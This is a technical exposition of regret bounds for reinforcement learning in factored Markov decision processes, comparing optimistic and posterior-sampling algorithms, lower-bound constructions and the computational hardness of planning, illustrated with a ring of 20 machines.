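In the ring with 10-step episodes, m = 20, H = 10, J = 8 and K = 2. Take δ = 0.05. The total reward per step is at most 1, so no learner can lose more than T in T steps, and a regret bound is informative only when it is below T. This happens once

T > 225 m²H²JK log(12mJT/δ).

For 20 machines, the factor in front of the logarithm is 1.44 × 10⁸ and the logarithm is about 33, so the threshold is about 4.7 × 10⁹ steps, or about 150 years at one step per second. The table compares this threshold with the flat count SA, the number of steps T at which the flat lower bound √(SAT) equals T. It also gives the threshold for a flat upper bound with explicit constants, HS√(30AT log(SAT)), which Osband and colleagues proved for PSRL without factoring.

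| Steps before the quantity falls below T | 20 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Factored bound, UCRL-Factored | 4.7 × 10⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Flat lower bound without its constant (SA) | 2.2 × 10⁷ | 4.5 × 10¹³ |
| Flat upper bound, PSRL | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10³¹ |

The factored threshold is about 200 times the flat count for 20 machines and about 2,000 times smaller than the flat count for 40. This comparison is weak evidence about which approach is better at 20 machines, because it ignores the constants in the flat lower bound while the factored figure includes a large constant. The two upper bounds are easier to compare, and they show factoring helping at both sizes.

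Rescaling the rewards does not lower the threshold. If each machine could earn up to 1 per step instead of 1/20, the largest possible loss and the span of the value function would both be 20 times as large.

These thresholds don't estimate how long learning takes, because the proof's bounds are loose. Using only the leading term, with 4 in place of 15, lowers the 20-machine figure to about 3 × 10⁸ steps. Converting L1 errors to Bellman errors loosens the bound much more. Suppose that machine 7 is down, the other machines are up and the administrator repairs machine 7. The optimistic model gives machine 8 a probability of 0.76 of staying up when the true probability is 0.475, every other row is correct, and only one reward remains after the current one. Machine 8 affects that reward by at most 1/20, so the Bellman error is 0.286/20, or 0.014. The proof treats every machine's error as if it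 could change the value by the full span of 1, so it multiplies half of the L1 error of 0.57 by 1 and gets 0.286.

### Optimism compared with sampling

The two algorithms have nearly the same regret bound, but the bound for UCRL-Factored holds with high probability in every environment that has the given scopes, while the bound for PSRL is an average over environments drawn from the prior. If a class of environments has a prior probability of 1%, the expected regret within that class could be up to 100 times the PSRL bound. Osband and colleagues show that for any class with positive prior probability, the regret still grows more slowly than T^α for every α above 1/2, but this result doesn't specify how large T must be before that happens.

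In return, PSRL needs less computation than UCRL-Factored. It plans for a single known model in each episode, so it is oracle-efficient whenever sampling from the posterior is easy. UCRL-Factored has to search over policies and models at once, and Deng and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for this search.

Sampling also tends to perform better in simulations. Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with UCRL2 on RiverSwim, a flat problem with six states in a line. The agent can drift left with the current for a small reward, or repeatedly swim right against it for a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps, split into 20-step episodes, total regret averaged about 69 for PSRL and 1,260 for UCRL2.

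Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, attribute the difference to the shape of the confidence sets. A set built from separate intervals includes the very unlikely model in which every estimate is wrong in the favourable direction at once. Suppose that all 20 machines in the ring are down, that the learner has 400 observations of each relevant row after 1,000 episodes, and that the observed frequencies match the true recovery probability of 0.0238. On average, about 0.5 machines recover without repair. The optimistic model raises each probability to 0.31 and predicts 6.2 recoveries. In a model drawn from the posterior, errors in different rows partly cancel, and the prediction is about 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04.

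### Later uses of the decomposition

The 2016 paper gives a general method for bounding the regret of optimistic algorithms. The proof builds confidence sets, splits the regret at the value of the imagined model, drops the part that optimism makes negative, and bounds the rest by counting visits. Osband and Van Roy prove that if this method gives an optimistic algorithm a regret bound f, then the expected regret of PSRL under any prior is at most 2f + 2, with δ set to 1/T. PSRL needs the confidence sets only for its proof, so better sets improve its bound without changing the algorithm.

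Goo and Hong (2026) point out a limit to this transfer in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*. UCBVI, a flat algorithm with the best possible rate, adds bonuses to its value estimates at each step. The resulting values need not be the optimal values of any single model, so its proof does not fit the recipe and its bound does not automatically carry over to PSRL.

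Goo and Hong prove the best rate for PSRL with a different proof. They start from the same split, but compare the drawn model and the true one each with the observed frequencies. They can then evaluate each model's transition error with that model's own value function, for which a sharper inequality holds. This leaves one extra term for the difference between the value functions. Their bound is of order H√(SAT) for flat MDPs whose tables may change from step to step within an episode, and matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when T is large.

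Their theorem allows any prior, including one in which what the learner sees in one state changes its beliefs about others. A prior that encodes the ring's scopes has this property because many states share the same local row. The theorem therefore covers PSRL on the ring, but its bound still grows with S and A and is no tighter for the sharing. Goo and Hong leave richer structured models to future work.

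The split also works without confidence sets. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) applies it to environments in which part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions. The learner follows the best policy for its estimated model. That model may underestimate the optimal policy's value, so the proof also has to bound this error, which a proof for an optimistic algorithm could drop.

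Work on factored MDPs has mostly kept the decomposition and changed the confidence sets. *Improved Exploration in Factored Average-Reward MDPs* (2020) introduces DBN-UCRL, which replaces the L1 set for each row with Bernstein-type intervals for the individual probabilities. Their width depends on the variance as well as the number of observations, so the intervals are narrower for probabilities close to 0 or 1. For the ring's entry of 0.0238, the main part of the width is about 30% of its size for a probability of one half.

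## F-UCBVI, F-EULER and the lower bounds: how small regret can be

A flat MDP is a factored MDP with a single variable, so K = S and J = SA. UCRL-Factored's regret bound, of order mH√(JKT), then becomes HS√(AT), while the best flat algorithms reach √(HSAT). The 2014 analysis therefore gives a bound that is larger by a factor of √(HS) in the flat case. Two groups removed this gap by adapting newer flat methods. *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Tian, Qian and Sra, 2020) introduced F-UCBVI and F-EULER, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced FMDP-BF. All three algorithms work in episodes of H steps and need the scopes in advance. They use the factored structure to reduce the data needed, but they don't reduce computation because they still run value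 iteration over every state.

### The source of the extra √K

UCRL-Factored's confidence sets have an L1 radius of order √(K/n). A small L1 distance makes the estimated mean of every function of the next value accurate, which is more than a regret proof requires.

The proof for the flat algorithm UCBVI needs this accuracy mainly for one function, the optimal value function V*, which does not depend on the data. n observations of a state-action pair give the learner n sampled next states, and V* takes a value between 0 and H at each. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of these values is within H√(L/(2n)) of the true mean with high probability, where L is a logarithmic factor. The number of possible next states does not appear outside the logarithm. With the same L, the L1 argument gives an error bound √K times as large, where √K is about 1.4 for a machine that is up or down and 10 for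 a machine with 100 levels of wear.

UCBVI computes values backwards from the end of the episode and adds a bonus b(x) to each estimate. Suppose that its values for step h+1 are at least as high as V*. At step h they then exceed V* by at least

(estimated mean of V* at the next step) − (true mean of V* at the next step) + b(x).

If the values at step h+1 are optimistic and the bonus at step h is at least as large as the estimation error for V*, the values at step h are optimistic too. By induction, this holds back to the first step. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares using bonuses with searching a set of models in flat MDPs. UCRL2, which searches a set of models, has regret of order S√(H³AT), while UCBVI, which uses bonuses, has regret of order H√(SAT).

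### Why the bonuses do not simply add up

The obvious extension to factored MDPs gives each variable its own bonus and adds the bonuses. The total bonus would then be Σ H√(L/(2N_i(x))), where N_i(x) is the number of observations of the row of variable i's table that applies to x.

To prove optimism this way, we would ideally bound the error of the joint model by the sum of the errors from misestimating one variable at a time. This bound holds for L1 distances, but Tian and colleagues point out that it can fail for the mean of a single function, even with two binary variables. For example, if two machines are each up with probability 1/2, and the value function is 1 when they have the same status and 0 otherwise, the true mean is 0.5. If the learner misestimates only one of the probabilities, its estimated mean is still exactly 0.5, so the separate errors are both zero. If it estimates both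 as 0.6, its estimated mean is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, an error of 0.02.

Replacing the tables one at a time, as in the L1 proof, gives changes that add up exactly to the joint error. But each change involves V* averaged over the estimated behaviour of some other variables. This average depends on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality does not directly apply. The L1 inequality does, but it brings back the √K.

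This difficulty disappears for binary variables. The error in the mean of any function is then the error in one probability times the difference between the function's two values, which is at most H. The simple sum of bonuses is therefore large enough for the ring of 20 machines, and a repair is necessary only for variables with three or more values.

### The cross-factor bonus

Tian and colleagues separate the part of the error that depends on two estimates at once. For two variables with true distributions p and q and estimates p̂ and q̂,

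p̂q̂ − pq = (p̂ − p)q + p(q̂ − q) + (p̂ − p)(q̂ − q).

In the terms (p̂ − p)q and p(q̂ − q), one variable has its true distribution. Averaging V* over that distribution gives a fixed function, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The last term is a product of two errors, which accounts for the whole 0.02 in the example. Applying the L1 inequality to each error bounds its effect by H√(2K₁L/N₁)√(2K₂L/N₂). For m variables, the bonus becomes

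b(x) = Σ_i H√(L/(2N_i(x))) + Σ_{i<j} 2HL√(K_iK_j/(N_i(x)N_j(x))).

The number of values K appears only in the cross-factor part, which shrinks like 1/N rather than 1/√N.

At the start of each episode, F-UCBVI estimates every local table and multiplies the estimates into a joint model. It computes values backwards from the last step, adding the bonus b(x) at each step and capping the result at the largest reward still possible. It then follows the policy that maximizes these values. If the rewards are unknown, it adds a similar bonus for each local reward term.

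The regret is at most about the sum of the bonuses and estimation errors along the learner's path. As in the proof for UCRL-Factored, the terms 1/√N_i for one table add up to at most about 2√(J_iT), where J_i is the number of scope values of variable i. The cross-factor terms add up to only about √(J_iJ_j) times a logarithm, because the sum of 1/N grows logarithmically. With high probability, the regret of F-UCBVI is therefore of order

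Σ √(H²J_iT)

up to logarithms, once T exceeds a polynomial in m, H and the sizes of the local tables. Unknown rewards add Σ √(J_jT), summed over the reward terms, with J_j the number of scope values of term j.

The bonuses are very large at first. In the ring with ten-step episodes and δ = 0.05, L is about 23 after 1,000 episodes. With this L, and if every relevant row is observed equally often, it takes about 29,000 observations per row before the bonus falls below 10, the largest total reward in an episode. Without the cross-factor part, which is unnecessary for the ring's binary variables, 4,700 would be enough.

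### F-EULER: bonuses that depend on the variance

F-UCBVI's bonus allows for the possibility that each variable could change the value by as much as H. F-EULER replaces this worst case by an estimate of the variance. For variable i, it averages the next state's value over all the other variables and computes the variance that remains when only variable i is random. The main part of its bonus is

2√(L · variance_i / N_i(x)).

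The true variance depends on V*, which is unknown. F-EULER therefore computes an upper and a lower estimate of the optimal values and adds a term for the difference between them. It also needs a cross-factor part, with a constant of 11 instead of 2.

The variances cannot be large at every step. Consider the total reward in an episode under the learner's policy. It lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H². By the law of total variance, the expected variances of the next state's value, added over the H steps, come to no more than this. The average variance per step is therefore at most H, whereas Hoeffding's inequality allows for H² at every step. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum of √(variance/N) gives regret of order

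Σ √(HJ_iT).

For a single variable this is √(HSAT), the best possible rate for flat MDPs.

Tian and colleagues also prove a bound that adapts to the problem, Σ √(Q_iJ_iT), where Q_i is the largest variance that variable i causes in the next state's optimal value. F-EULER does not need Q_i as an input. In the ring, the effect of a machine's status spreads to at most one more machine per step, so it changes the total of the nine rewards that remain after the first step by at most (1 + 2 + … + 9)/20 = 2.25. The standard deviation is at most half of this range, or 1.125, so Q_i is at most about 1.3, compared with H² = 100 in F-UCBVI's bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term falls from 566√T for F-UCBVI to 64√T.

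This improvement appears in the guarantee only when T is large. The full bound for F-EULER with known rewards contains an additional term of order m³H²K^1.5 J, which grows with T only through logarithms. For the ring, this term is about 1.8 × 10⁷. Without constants and logarithms, F-EULER's worst-case bound of 1.8 × 10⁷ + 179√T falls below UCRL-Factored's 800√T only after about 8.5 × 10⁸ steps. The logarithms delay this crossover further because the additional term contains L^2.5.

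### Dividing one variance among the variables

F-EULER's worst-case bound is a sum of m terms of size √(HJT) when all tables have J rows. Each term allows for one variable causing the full variance of the episode's reward. Chen and colleagues use the fact that the variables must share this variance.

For any function V of the next state, the variance splits exactly into m parts. The part for variable i is the variance due to that variable once the values of variables 1 to i−1 are known, averaged over those values and over variables i+1 to m in the appropriate order:

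σ_i² = E over variables 1, …, i−1 of [ Var over variable i of ( E over variables i+1, …, m of V ) ].

For example, let two machines each be up independently with probability 1/2, and let V be 1 if both are up and 0 otherwise. The variance of V is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Given only the status of machine 1, the expected value of V is 1/2 if machine 1 is up and 0 if it is down, so σ₁² = 1/16. Machine 2 affects V only when machine 1 is up, which happens half the time, and the variance of V is then 1/4, so σ₂² = 1/2 × 1/4 = 2/16. The sum σ₁² + σ₂² is 3/16, which equals the variance of V.

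Chen and colleagues extend this identity to whole episodes with a Bellman equation for variances. The variance of the remaining reward equals the variance of the current reward, plus the m parts for the current transition, plus the expected variance of the reward from the next step onwards. The sum of the parts over all variables and steps is therefore at most H². F-EULER's analysis bounds the sum for each variable separately by H², which gives mH² in total.

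FMDP-BF uses estimates of σ_i² in its bonuses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m terms whose squared sizes share a fixed total add up to at most √m times what one term would be with the whole total. With known rewards, the regret is therefore of order

√(mHJT),

which is √m lower than F-EULER's bound and √(mHK) lower than UCRL-Factored's. For the ring, the leading term is 40√T. Unknown rewards add a term of order √(JT) when the total reward is an average of the local rewards, as it is in the ring.

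Most of this saving comes from the analysis rather than the new bonus. The variances in F-EULER's bonus also never add up to more than the total variance (in the example with two machines, they are 1/16 each), so bounding their sum instead of each one separately would remove √m from F-EULER's leading term too.

Knowing other kinds of structure can worsen the dependence on the horizon. According to Steier, the number of episodes scales with H³ for flat MDPs, H⁴ for linear MDPs and up to H⁶ for kernel models. FMDP-BF's regret, however, grows like √H for fixed T, as in the corresponding flat problem.

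### Learning with a limited budget

Chen and colleagues apply their algorithm to problems in which every action uses up resources. A robot, for instance, starts each episode with a full battery and has to stop when the battery is empty. The limit applies within each episode, so the best action can depend on how much of each resource is left. Other work on constrained learning limits expected resource use or total use over all episodes.

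The state must therefore include the remaining budgets. With c resources and b possible levels of each, there are Sb^c combined states, and a flat algorithm has regret of order √(HSAb^cT). With three resources and 50 levels, the budgets multiply the number of states by 125,000 and the regret bound by about 354.

A factored description avoids most of this cost. The original state moves independently of the budgets, and each budget depends only on its previous level, the state and the action. Applying FMDP-BF to this description gives regret of roughly √(HSA(1 + cb)T), which lowers the multiplier from 354 to about 12. The learner also knows that the new budget is the old one minus the cost, and that the cost does not depend on how much is left. It therefore needs to estimate only one cost distribution per resource for each state and action, which reduces the regret to order

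√(cHSAT(log(SAT) + c log b)).

The number of budget levels now appears only inside a logarithm. The proof assumes that costs are multiples of a fixed unit and can take only finitely many values. Planning still takes time exponential in the number of resources, and Chen and colleagues note that the knapsack problem with several constraints is already NP-hard.

### Lower bounds depend on the scopes

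For flat episodic MDPs, the lower bound of order √(HSAT) comes from a three-state MDP. The first action leads from a starting state to either a good state, with reward 1 per step, or a bad one, with reward 0. The agent then stays there until the episode ends. Each episode is like one round of a multi-armed bandit, the one-state problem behind the √(AT) bound, except that reaching the good state yields a total reward of H−1. Over T/H episodes, the agent's regret is at least about H√(AT/H) = √(HAT). Making S/3 copies of this MDP and starting each episode in a random copy multiplies the bound by about √S.

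The usual lower-bound construction for average-reward problems comes from Auer and colleagues. Tian and colleagues found that extending it directly to episodes gives a bound of only √(HSAT/log T), because the restarts between episodes interrupt the process.

If transition probabilities may vary from step to step, the flat lower bound rises to order H√(SAT). *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) uses a tree of states for this case. The learner has to find when to enter the tree, which leaf to reach and which action to take there. The number of possible entry times is proportional to H, so there are about H times as many possibilities to test.

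No single formula of this kind, including the natural guess Σ √(HJ_iT), holds for every factored structure. Tian and colleagues give two simple exceptions to that guess. If actions do not affect the transitions, the learner does not need to learn the transition tables and faces only a bandit problem in the rewards. Its regret is zero if actions do not affect the rewards either. If the rewards depend only on the current action, the state is irrelevant, so the learner again does not need the transition tables.

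For a large class of other structures, they prove a lower bound of order max √(HJ_iT), with the maximum over the variables. It applies when every variable has at least three values and depends on itself and on at least one part of the action. Because each variable depends on itself, it can keep a good or bad value for the rest of the episode. The values of the other variables in its scope label separate copies of the bandit problem, so the bound includes every scope value.

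A variable can also influence itself through others. In a second construction, a "good" value moves around a loop of variables, and the learner earns a reward as long as any variable in the loop has that value. The lower bound then holds with the maximum taken over all variables that belong to such a loop and depend on an action. Neither theorem covers the ring, whose machines have only two values each. It is still not fully known how the lower bound depends on the scopes.

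Tian and colleagues call F-EULER optimal up to logarithmic factors for these structures, but they count the number of variables, m, as a logarithmic factor because it is at most log₂ S. F-EULER's upper bound is a sum over variables and the lower bound is a maximum, so the two can differ by a factor of m, which is 20 for the ring.

Chen and colleagues prove a different lower bound, which averages √(HJ_iT) over the variables. It requires only that log₂ K_i is at most H/2 for each variable. When all tables have J rows, the bound is of order √(HJT), which is still a factor of √m below FMDP-BF's regret.

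### An instance that forces the learner to take the tables one at a time

Rosenberg and Mansour closed this last gap by constructing a harder problem, in which the learner can learn about only one table row at a time. Earlier lower bounds did not grow with m because a learner normally receives information about every table at every step.

The problem contains mK^ζ separate bandits, each with A actions, where ζ is the number of variables that identify a bandit at a given position. The environment presents them in blocks of 2 + log₂ m steps:

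1. A few random bits select one of m positions. The ζ neighbouring "value" variables that start at this position take random values from 1 to K, and all other value variables are blank.
2. The learner chooses an action. At each position a reward bit reads the ζ value variables that start there. If any of them is blank, the bit becomes 0. Only the bit at the selected position sees no blanks, and it becomes 1 with the probability that the corresponding bandit assigns to the action.
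3. Over the remaining steps, the environment combines the reward bits in pairs until it is clear whether any of them was 1. If so, the learner receives a reward of 1.

Combining the bits in pairs keeps the scopes small, because each new bit depends only on two earlier bits and a counter. For example, with m = 16, K = 2 and ζ = 4, there are 256 bandits and each block takes six steps, so the learner needs about 1.5 million steps to face every bandit 1,000 times.

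In T steps, the learner faces each bandit about T/(mK^ζ log m) times. Its regret on a bandit with A actions after n rounds is at least of order √(An). Adding this over all bandits gives a total of order

√(mK^ζAT/log m).

In the episodic version, the learner faces one bandit per episode and keeps receiving the same reward until the episode ends, which adds a factor of √H. A reward bit's table has about K^ζA rows for the relevant step, so the resulting bound matches FMDP-BF's √(mHJT) up to logarithmic factors.

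Rosenberg and Mansour describe this as the first lower bound that grows exponentially with the scope size. The bound of Tian and colleagues already contains J_i, which is exponential in the scope size, so the clearer advance is the additional factor of √m. In the construction, each value variable has to depend on all the bits that select the position, so its scope contains more than log₂ m variables. In the ring, log₂ m is about 4.3 but the scopes have only three variables, so the theorem does not show that the factor of √m is unavoidable there.

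### The bounds side by side

Newer results mostly concern flat MDPs or more specific structures. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers environments whose many observed states belong to a few hidden groups. Its algorithm learns the groups and then uses bonuses suited to them. This lowers regret by a factor of √(SA) compared with methods for linear MDPs, where S is the number of groups. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* gives regret of order √(HS₀T) when the learner must estimate only the uncontrolled part of the state, which has S₀ possible values.

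*Bellman Residual Bracketing* also determines, up to constant factors, how many samples a learner needs in discounted flat MDPs when it can request them. According to *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024), the best sample bounds for factored MDPs replace the number of state-action pairs with the sum of the local table sizes. In *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs*, Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) study discounted problems in which a random context appears before each action. If the rewards and transitions are known, the number of samples needed to find a good policy does not grow with the number of states.

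The table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that matter only for small T. Its bounds are for known rewards and equal table sizes. The lower bound in the factored rows is Rosenberg and Mansour's, which requires scopes of more than log₂ m variables. With the earlier lower bound of √(HJT), each gap in these rows is larger by a factor of √m.

| Setting | Upper bound | Lower bound | Remaining gap |
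|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, episodic, fixed transitions | √(HSAT) | √(HSAT) | none |
| Flat, episodic, transitions vary by step | H√(SAT) | H√(SAT) | none |
| Factored, UCRL-Factored (2014) | mH√(JKT) | √(mHJT) | √(mHK) |
| Factored, F-UCBVI (2020) | mH√(JT) | √(mHJT) | √(mH) |
| Factored, F-EULER (2020) | m√(HJT) | √(mHJT) | √m |
| Factored, FMDP-BF (2020) | √(mHJT) | √(mHJT) | none |
| Flat with c budgets (2020) | c√(HSAT) | √(HSAT) | at most c |
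| Flat, discounted, samples on request (2026) | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples | none |
| Random contexts, known rewards and transitions, samples on request (2026) | 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples | 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples | none |

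## Planning in a known factored MDP: why it is intractable

The regret bounds count steps in the environment and exclude the computation a learner does between them. Access to a planner would make that computation tractable for some algorithms, though not for FMDP-BF. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for planning itself, and for very long horizons provably none exists.

### Three computational burdens

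F-UCBVI, F-EULER and FMDP-BF sweep through every state, which Tian and colleagues acknowledge takes as much computation as planning in a nonfactored MDP. For the ring of 20 machines with ten-step episodes, the sweep makes about 220 million updates before each episode, and each update averages over the possible next states. An ordinary planner cannot directly replace these sweeps, because F-UCBVI caps its values at every step, which an ordinary planner does not do, and F-EULER computes its bonuses from the variance of the values that the sweep produces.

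UCRL-Factored has to search a confidence set for the model and policy that together give the highest value. Deng and colleagues note that planning for a family of models is generally no easier than planning for one.

Posterior sampling plans only in the model it has drawn. DBN-E3 and factored R-max also plan in one given model at a time, as does DORL, an optimistic algorithm that Xu and Tewari published in 2020. With a planner, both DORL and posterior sampling with independent priors on the table rows avoid exponential time, although Rosenberg and Mansour name DORL as the only earlier regret-minimising algorithm that does.

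| Calculation | Algorithms | Cost if each call to an ordinary planner is one step |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep through every state | F-UCBVI, F-EULER, FMDP-BF | exponential in the number of variables |
| Search a confidence set for the best model and policy | UCRL-Factored | no polynomial-time method known |
| Plan in one given model | DBN-E3, factored R-max, posterior sampling, DORL | polynomial |

### A single step that solves 3-SAT

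Planning in a known factored MDP can be hard even with no randomness and only one step, as a reduction from 3-SAT shows. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause has three conditions, each requiring a particular variable to be true or to be false, and the clause is true if at least one condition holds. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes all the clauses true.

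3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

A formula with n variables and c clauses can be encoded as a factored MDP with one state and a horizon of one step. The action consists of n yes-or-no factors, one per variable. Each clause becomes a reward term whose scope is the clause's three variables. The term is worth 1/c if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. Its table has eight rows, seven of which contain 1/c. The total reward of an action is the fraction of clauses it makes true.

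For example, consider the formula

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or not x₃ or not x₄).

Setting only x₁ to "yes" makes the middle clause false and earns a reward of 2/3. Setting x₃ to "yes" as well makes all three clauses true and earns 1.

The best action earns 1 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The model consists of 8c numbers, and adding up the rewards of a proposed action is easy. A planner that found the best action in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 actions.

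A planner with a small enough error would also solve the satisfiability problem. If any clause is false, the reward is at most 1 − 1/c, so when the formula is satisfiable, any action less than 1/c below the optimum satisfies every clause. Allowing larger errors does not help much. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always satisfy more than a fraction 7/8 + δ of the clauses of a satisfiable formula, for any fixed δ > 0. If every clause names three different variables, setting each variable by a coin flip satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. An error of 1/8 is thus easy to achieve, but achieving any smaller fixed error is NP-hard.

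This MDP is hard because it has so many actions, whereas the ring has only 21. However, planning remains hard with only two actions if the agent sets the variables one at a time. Let the state contain the n variables and a clock of n + 1 bits, exactly one of which is on. The "on" bit moves one place at each step. While bit k is on, the action (0 or 1) becomes the value of variable k, and the other variables keep their values. Each variable's next value depends on its current value, its clock bit and the action. When the last clock bit comes on, the agent collects the same clause rewards as before. No scope contains more than four variables, and the horizon is n + 1.

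### How the difficulty grows with the horizon

Chance makes planning harder still. In the version with a clock, suppose a fair coin sets every second variable. The agent sees the result of each flip before its next choice, and it wins if all clauses are true at the end. A chain of c further variables can check this with small scopes, since each one reads only one clause and the previous variable in the chain. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) uses the name "stochastic satisfiability" for the question of whether the agent can win with a probability above 1/2.

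This problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. A satisfying assignment is a short proof that the answer to a 3-SAT problem is yes, but a winning strategy here needs a reply to every sequence of coin flips, and with n variables there are about 2^(n/2) sequences.

*Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) determined the exact complexity of deciding, given a compact model, whether some policy reaches a goal with at least a given probability. This problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent may take only polynomially many steps. Without this limit, it is complete for EXP (also called EXPTIME), the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

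An optimal policy may be too large to write down, so *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 1997) studies whether a good plan of polynomial size exists. Its example is building a sand castle. Digging a moat succeeds with probability 0.5. Building the castle succeeds with probability 0.5 with a moat and 0.25 without one. The fixed sequence "dig, dig, build" yields a castle with probability 0.4375. A conditional plan that digs up to three times, stopping once there is a moat, and then builds succeeds with probability 0.46875 and digs only 1.75 times on average. A plan with a loop can keep trying until the castle is built.

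Even evaluating a given plan is hard in general. Goldsmith and colleagues show this with a model that has only one action. The first step sets n variables by fair coin flips, and the next leads to the goal if they satisfy a given formula. Deciding whether the plan reaches the goal at least half the time therefore requires deciding whether at least half of the 2^n assignments satisfy the formula. This problem is complete for PP, the class that covers majority questions of this kind. Finding a good plan without loops means guessing a plan and then evaluating it, which is complete for the corresponding class NP^PP.

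| Plans allowed | Compact model | State-by-state model | What rules out a polynomial-time method for the compact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any policy, unlimited steps | EXP-complete | P-complete | a theorem (P ≠ EXP) |
| Any policy, polynomially many steps | PSPACE-complete | P-complete | the assumption P ≠ PSPACE |
| Polynomial-size plan with loops | PSPACE-complete | P-complete | the assumption P ≠ PSPACE |
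| Polynomial-size plan with conditions, no loops | NP^PP-complete | P-complete | the assumption P ≠ NP^PP |
| Fixed sequence of actions | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete | the assumption P ≠ NP^PP |

The classes are nested: P ⊆ NP ⊆ PP ⊆ NP^PP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP. Nobody has proved that any single inclusion in this chain is strict, but P and EXP differ by the time hierarchy theorem, which states that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. For example, consider deciding whether a program, given its own text of length n as input, answers "yes" within 2^n steps. Running the program for 2^n steps decides this in exponential time. If a polynomial-time method existed, one could write a program that applies the method to its input and gives the opposite answer. Run on its own text, made long enough for the run to finish within 2^n steps, this program would answer "yes"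 exactly when it does not, which is a contradiction.

Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, use this distinction to separate "probably intractable" problems, which are complete for NP, NP^PP or PSPACE, from "provably intractable" ones, which are EXP-complete or worse. The journal article *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000) applies the classification to processes that run for a finite time, including some described so succinctly that computing an optimal policy in polynomial time is provably impossible.

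The learning theorems are useful mainly when the horizon H is short, because their bounds grow with H. When the horizon is polynomial, a planner can compute the optimal value of a state using polynomial memory. It searches the tree of possible futures one path at a time, storing only the current path and a running total for each step along it. This method is impractical, since the ring with H = 10 has more than 10^66 paths, but it shows that the problem is in PSPACE. A proof that short-horizon planning takes more than polynomial time would therefore also prove P ≠ PSPACE. The intractability of planning in the setting of the regret bounds thus depends on an assumption that is widely believed but unproved.

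The unconditional result requires horizons that can be exponentially long. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, note that extending it to discounted rewards may require a discount factor exponentially close to 1. With 20 binary variables, this could mean 1 − γ = 2^(−20), or an effective horizon of about a million steps.

Long horizons make planning difficult even without factoring. Kiefer, Novotný and colleagues proved that computing an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP is EXP-complete when the horizon is written in binary. Twenty binary digits can describe a horizon of a million steps, so value iteration may need exponentially many sweeps in the length of the input.

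### Approximate planning

Near-optimal planning is also intractable, which matters because a learner needs only a near-optimal policy. Lusena and colleagues proved that finding a policy within any fixed additive distance k of the optimum is EXP-hard for MDPs described by dynamic Bayesian networks. It follows, without any unproved assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem.

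The proof turns a logic circuit into a game. The agent starts at the output gate and moves backwards towards the inputs. At an OR gate it chooses which of the two incoming wires to follow, and at an AND gate it follows one picked by a coin flip. It receives a reward if it reaches an input whose value is 1. If the circuit outputs 1, the agent can always get the reward by choosing correctly at each OR gate. If the circuit outputs 0, every policy has some chance of missing it. NOT gates require one extra bit, which swaps the roles of AND and OR and of 0 and 1. A factored state can store a gate's number in binary, so a few variables can describe a circuit with exponentially many gates, and evaluating such circuits is EXP-complete.

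The chance of taking a losing path can be tiny, because a path may pass through exponentially many coin flips. To make the difference in value exceed k, Lusena and colleagues set the reward to 2^(2^(q+k+1)), where q is the size of the compact description. For q = 10 and k = 1, this is about 10^1233. If we rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, as the regret bounds require, the theorem only rules out achieving errors too small to matter to any learner.

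Their networks also let a variable's next value depend on other variables' next values, which the product formula does not allow. This difference is minor because one can split each step into several smaller ones that update the variables in turn, though this lengthens the horizon.

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) uses a construction that fits the definition of a factored MDP, has modest rewards and starts from an Arthur–Merlin game. In this game Arthur, a verifier who can flip coins and run polynomial-time computations, questions Merlin, a prover with unlimited computing power, about whether a given statement is true. If the statement is true, Merlin has a strategy that always convinces Arthur. If it is false, Arthur rejects with overwhelming probability whatever Merlin replies. By a well-known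 theorem, every problem in PSPACE has such a game.

In the MDP, the state is the full memory of Arthur's computer, and the agent plays Merlin. At each step, Merlin sends Arthur one bit, Arthur flips a coin, or Arthur continues his calculation. A Turing machine changes only the part of its memory next to its read-write head, so each bit depends on a constant number of others. The reward depends only on one bit, which records whether Arthur has accepted.

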